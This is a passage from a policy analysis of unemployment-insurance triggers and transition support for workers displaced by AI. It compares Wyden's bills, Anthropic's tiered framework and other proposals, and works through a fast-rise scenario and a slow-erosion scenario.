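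Requiring two consecutive falls keeps relief going in a long slump, but it could end relief by accident in a milder one. A three-month average falls whenever the newest month's rate is lower than the rate for the month it replaces. If unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.6% and stayed near there, ordinary monthly fluctuations would eventually produce two falls in a row, and the extra weeks would stop even though the lost jobs had not returned.

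People already drawing EB when it turns off could use their remaining weeks for up to six months. This would prevent sudden cut-offs like those of 2012, but it would also make false alarms more expensive, because payments would continue after the mistake became clear. The Sahm signal of July 2024 would have made 13 extra weeks of benefits available in every state when national unemployment was 4.3%.

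Dropping the look-back would also keep extended benefits on all the time in places with permanently high unemployment. Puerto Rico, where unemployment was 6.1% in the spring of 2026, would have been paying them then, with the same risk of encouraging short seasonal jobs as in New Brunswick.

The national test would also bring back a kind of test that Congress abolished in 1981. National unemployment stayed at or above 5.5% from the summer of 2008 to early 2015, so every state would have paid extra weeks of benefits for most of seven years, including North Dakota, where unemployment was about 3% in 2012. But a national test helps people in areas too small to move their state's figures. Limiting the national test to the basic 13 weeks would keep much of that protection at a lower cost, but the bill applies the higher tiers nationally as well.

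### Help that needs no trigger

Much of what the 2025 bill offers would be available whatever the unemployment rate. Every state would have to provide at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Benefits would replace 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a ceiling of at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Most states now replace about half of earnings.

In a state where that average is $1,300, the ceiling would have to be at least $867. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750. A programmer who had earned $2,500 a week might get only $867, or about 35% of their former pay. Well-paid office workers displaced by AI would still lose most of their income unless their state chose a higher ceiling.

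The bill would also create a Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week for unemployed people who get less than that, or nothing, from regular unemployment insurance. It would cover the self-employed and people looking for a first job. Most recipients could draw it for 26 weeks, a total of $6,500, and for longer when unemployment is high. Applicants would have to be looking for work, have an income below a limit, and either be at least 19 or have finished high school.

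This allowance would reach the group in which AI's effects seem to have appeared first. A graduate who has never held a job would qualify without proving anything about AI, and officials would not have to decide which occupations are exposed. The amount is low, though, and self-employed people can get more only when unemployment is above 7.5%, when a supplement would raise their payments to roughly 75% of what they earned in the last tax year. A self-employed translator who had earned $60,000 that year and lost work to AI would get about $865 a week with the supplement, but $250 if national unemployment was 5%.

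### What Wyden's new draft adds

The 2026 draft keeps the 2025 bill's 26-week minimum and 75% replacement rate. Its headings on EB also match the bill's: full federal funding, better triggers, more weeks at high unemployment and a transition for people with unused weeks. The draft moves the deadline for states to meet the new standards for regular benefits from January 2027 to January 2028.

The draft's main addition is a programme of Transition Wages. According to Blake, workers displaced by technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. A pilot scheme would help with tuition. The draft thus resembles Leibenluft's compromise, and officials would still need a way to tell who qualifies for the extra support.

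News reports differ on how long the benefits would last. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described the draft as doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, which suggests 26 regular weeks and 26 extra ones. The 2025 bill adds 52 weeks to the regular 26. Blake also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years for people in retraining. That matches the 2025 bill's structure, since 26 regular weeks, 52 extra weeks and another 26 for retraining add up to 104. If 52 weeks is the total, a worker in retraining would get only 78. The longer reading is therefore more likely, but this doesn't settle it, because the two-year figure could describe the retraining programme alone.

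Half a year of Transition Wages would cover only about a third of the median training course under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). A worker displaced during a slump could combine Transition Wages with extended unemployment benefits and finish a longer course. A worker displaced when unemployment is 5% and extended benefits are unavailable would have about a year of income in total.

### Anthropic's three tiers

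Anthropic's tiers are scenarios that suggest which policies to consider. Few of them work as triggers in the strict sense. The framework gives only approximate unemployment levels, and it does not set an averaging period or a minimum time that unemployment must stay at a level.

The lowest tier, at about 5% unemployment, contains measures that Anthropic recommends now. They include wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retrain workers instead of dismissing them, grants for training linked to particular employers, and easier entry to licensed occupations. The most ambitious measure is a government-supported investment account for every American, which people could use for retraining or moving house. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon.

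At about 10%, the framework proposes longer unemployment insurance, targeted support for the most troubled industries, and monthly payments for people who have exhausted their benefits and possibly for newcomers who have searched for work without success. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement at this point, as long as they applied to all companies, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Few other relief plans would try to reduce layoffs directly.

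The top tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". Monthly unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, and historians' estimates for 1933 are around 25%, so the threshold depends heavily on which peak is used. At this level, Anthropic would have governments consider extending benefits automatically and gradually moving everyone to the same payment, instead of basing payments on people's old wages. It also lists a universal basic income and public investment funds as possibilities, but says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for this tier.

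A threshold of 10% is very high for starting longer benefits. National unemployment reached 10.0% in only one month of the Great Recession, October 2009. By then, Congress's emergency programme had been running for over a year. The word "about" would allow longer benefits to start earlier, but someone would have to decide whether 8% or 9% is close enough.

The framework's most useful proposal for a trigger is to make Extended Benefits (EB) automatic and uniform across states. Anthropic places it among the measures for 10% unemployment, even though a trigger is useful only if Congress passes it before unemployment reaches that level. Anthropic also writes that governments should design such responses in advance. Moving this reform to the lowest tier would resolve the inconsistency.

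Anthropic expects some lower-tier policies to be phased out if the economy moves towards the top tier, since they could tie people's income more tightly to employment when jobs are disappearing. But the unemployment rate doesn't show whether lost jobs will come back, so someone would have to judge that from other evidence. Anthropic wants a small government unit to track AI's effects and warn when a response is needed. The unit could use indicators that are too noisy to release money automatically, though legislators could ignore its warnings.

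Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at when taxes on AI would begin. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share and lists taxes on AI use among possible sources of revenue. But these taxes appear only in the top tier, long after displacement has become severe by the company's own scale. The delay can be defended because early taxes could slow useful investment, though it is also the timing that costs AI companies least. The proposals are meant for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so parts of the framework may need revision by mid-2027.

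### Signs other than unemployment

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for the U.S. House in 2026, proposed an AI Dividend whose triggers rely less on unemployment. They include falling labour force participation, wage compression, and AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. These triggers would respond to harm that the unemployment rate does not capture.

None of these descriptions is precise enough to release money by itself. If productivity grows by 3% in a year and employment by 0.5%, whether jobs have kept pace depends on the gap the law allows, the period it covers and the method for separating AI's contribution from everything else. Measuring participation requires similar choices. Until a statute specifies them, the AI Dividend is a list of warning signs, and officials or legislators must decide whether to release the money.

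Its proposed funding is more concrete. The federal government could take shares in large AI companies or put a modest tax on AI use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Taking shares would avoid a new tax, but the shares could lose value in a crisis.

### Funds, boards and commissions

Other bills in Congress commit money or institutions to helping displaced workers without relying mainly on a threshold. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, describe a tax on large technology companies that would pay into an AI Horizon Fund. The money would support job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Jason Goldman, a former White House official, praises the bill for acting "before the disruption hits". A fund that starts early avoids having to choose a trigger, but the government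 must decide how much to spend before it knows how many workers will need help.

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a national board to support training and education as employers adopt AI. A board can change the courses it funds as it learns which jobs are disappearing. That flexibility suits training better than weekly benefits, because workers who rely on benefits mainly need to know that the next payment will come.

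Senator Warner also introduced a bipartisan bill in March to create a commission that would develop ways of helping workers adapt, according to his office (2026). This approach puts study before further legislation. Illinois legislators have considered similar studies, including a commission on AI and workforce transition.

New Jersey's proposed Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act would go further by letting workers displaced by AI draw 26 weeks of benefits beyond the state's usual 26, whatever the unemployment rate. Of the proposals, it makes the most direct offer to someone laid off in a healthy economy. It is also the closest to Trade Adjustment Assistance, because the extra weeks depend on the cause of the layoff. A worker displaced by AI could get 52 weeks of benefits while a colleague laid off the same day for another reason gets 26.

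*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labour unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring them into contact with non-union workers. Union funds already pay unemployment benefits in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The arrangement might protect a relief law from quiet cuts, since unions would notice changes to a formula even when few people were drawing benefits. It could also make the law a partisan target, and American unions would have to build much of the administration from scratch.

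### Who would pay?

Wyden would help fund relief with an excise tax on companies that operate data centres. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the same package would remove several tax breaks, including research credits and faster write-offs for new equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has been a leading proponent of taxing the industry, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports proposals to tax tokens and the energy that data centres use.

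These taxes would raise money from companies that benefit from AI, but they do not determine when to spend it. If heavy use of AI displaces many workers, tax receipts and claims may rise together. But if a collapse in AI investment causes a recession, receipts would fall while claims rose, so the programme would still need general revenue.

Wyden put the tax and the benefits in separate bills, so Congress could pass one without the other. The EB reform would still work without the new tax, because the 2025 version relies on federal funding.

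### The case against these plans

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Mike Solon, a former Senate aide, argue that safety nets slow adjustment. If displaced workers can live on benefits for longer, fewer of them may take a job in another occupation or town, and growing employers will find it harder to hire. Evidence from Missouri's benefit cut supports their argument.

The effect of Wyden's plans on work depends heavily on how much higher benefits lengthen unemployment. Mitman and Rabinovich's assumption implies that raising benefits by half, from 50% of wages to 75%, would lengthen unemployment by about 6%, or one week on an average claim of 15.4 weeks. The older estimates that Pei and Xie cite imply an increase of 20% to 40%, or about three to six weeks. If the higher estimates are right, the permanent increase in benefits could discourage work more than a trigger that operates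 only in slumps.

The argument that a long benefit could delay a worker's move is most persuasive when displacement is slow, because most employers are still hiring and the worker will have to move anyway. It is weaker when jobs are scarce, and it hardly applies to wage insurance, which pays people for returning to work.

Another objection is that general unemployment insurance reform would be enough. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason", and The Argument warns against elaborate schemes based on guesses about AI. The National Employment Law Project, which has long campaigned for better unemployment insurance, has endorsed Wyden's draft. General reform would deliver most of what the draft offers without requiring anyone to investigate layoffs.

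Equitable Growth argues that large-scale displacement would call for more than unemployment insurance. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) adds that uncertainty about AI does not excuse failing to pass policies that would help workers today. This argument is persuasive for measures useful in any economy, such as a 26-week minimum for unemployment benefits, but less so for retraining, because the value of a course depends on which jobs survive.

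GovAI warns that overreacting could waste money, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. It also doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough in a severe shock. Unemployment insurance is clearly better placed to expand quickly because it already has a claims office in every state, although those offices struggled badly during the pandemic.

### A fast rise to 9%

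Suppose unemployment has been 4.0% for over a year, then rises half a percentage point a month to 9.0% in month 10 and stays there. Every state has the same rate as the country and has adopted EB's total-rate test. The insured rate stays below 5%, and Congress passes no emergency extension. The table shows the extra weeks of benefits available once statisticians publish each month's figure, about a month later.

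| Latest month of data | Three-month average | Extra weeks, current EB | Extra weeks, 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0 | 26 |
| 6 | 6.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 13 | 52 |
| 9 | 8.0% | 20 | 52 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 20 | 65 |
| 34 | 9.0% | 0 | 65 |

Someone laid off at the start of month 1 in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits would use them up at about the time current EB begins. Benefits under the 2025 bill would have started four months earlier, but this worker would still have been receiving regular benefits then. The bill would help this worker later by providing 91 weeks of benefits in total, enough to last until about month 21, compared with 46 weeks under current law. The earlier start would help people who were already out of work when the slump began and whose benefits run out in months 3 to 6.

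In Florida, a worker laid off on the same day gets 12 weeks of benefits under current law. Those would run out near the end of month 3, and the worker would then wait about four months for Extended Benefits (EB). The bill's 26-week minimum would close that gap without a trigger. In month 34, current EB would turn off because of its look-back, while benefits under the bill would continue until unemployment fell.

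Under Anthropic's framework, this shock would fall just below the 10% tier. Officials would probably treat 9% as close enough, but the first workers laid off would have used up their regular benefits when average unemployment was 6.5%. Unless Congress had already passed the automatic extension, they would depend on current EB or a new emergency law. In New Jersey, the state bill would give 52 weeks to workers who could show that AI had displaced them, and everyone else would rely on the federal programmes.

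### A slow erosion at 5%

Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 5% over five years and stays there, while labour force participation falls from 61.8% to 59.8%. With today's adult population, about 7 million fewer people would have jobs. Roughly 5.5 million of them would have left the labour force, so only about one in five would be counted as unemployed.

The Sahm rule would never be triggered, because unemployment rises by only 0.2 percentage points a year. The 5.5% test would not be met either. Neither the current Extended Benefits (EB) program nor the 2025 bill's version would add any weeks of benefits, even though employment falls almost as much as in the fast case.

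| Plan | Fast rise to 9% | Slow erosion at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Up to 20 extra weeks from month 7 | Regular benefits only |
| Wyden's 2025 bill | Up to 65 extra weeks, starting in month 3 | Higher regular benefits, and $250 a week for graduates and freelancers |
| Wyden's 2026 draft | Longer benefits, and up to 26 weeks for workers in retraining | The same retraining support and a jobseeker's allowance |
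| Anthropic's framework | Officials consider longer benefits as unemployment nears 10% | Wage insurance and training, if Congress has passed them |
| New Jersey bill | 26 extra weeks for workers displaced by AI | 26 extra weeks for workers displaced by AI |

Blake's account gives no threshold for Transition Wages, so the entry for the 2026 draft assumes that they do not depend on the unemployment rate. If that is right, someone displaced in year three could retrain on half a year of extra income, and a graduate with no work history could draw the jobseeker's allowance. A worker who moved from a $50,000 job to a $35,000 one would get nothing from either Wyden bill after starting the new job, but could get wage insurance under Anthropic's lowest tier.

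Most of the 5.5 million people outside the labour force would be harder to reach. The Jobseeker Allowance requires them to look for work, retraining support requires them to enrol in a course, and wage insurance requires them to have a job. Because the allowance depends on searching, it might keep some people looking who would otherwise give up, but those who had already stopped would receive little.

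A participation trigger like the one Bores suggests could detect this loss, depending on how legislators wrote it. Participation drops by only 0.4 points a year, so a rule requiring a half-point fall within a year would not activate. A rule requiring a one-point fall from a fixed starting level would activate halfway through the third year, when about 2.8 million people had left the labour force.
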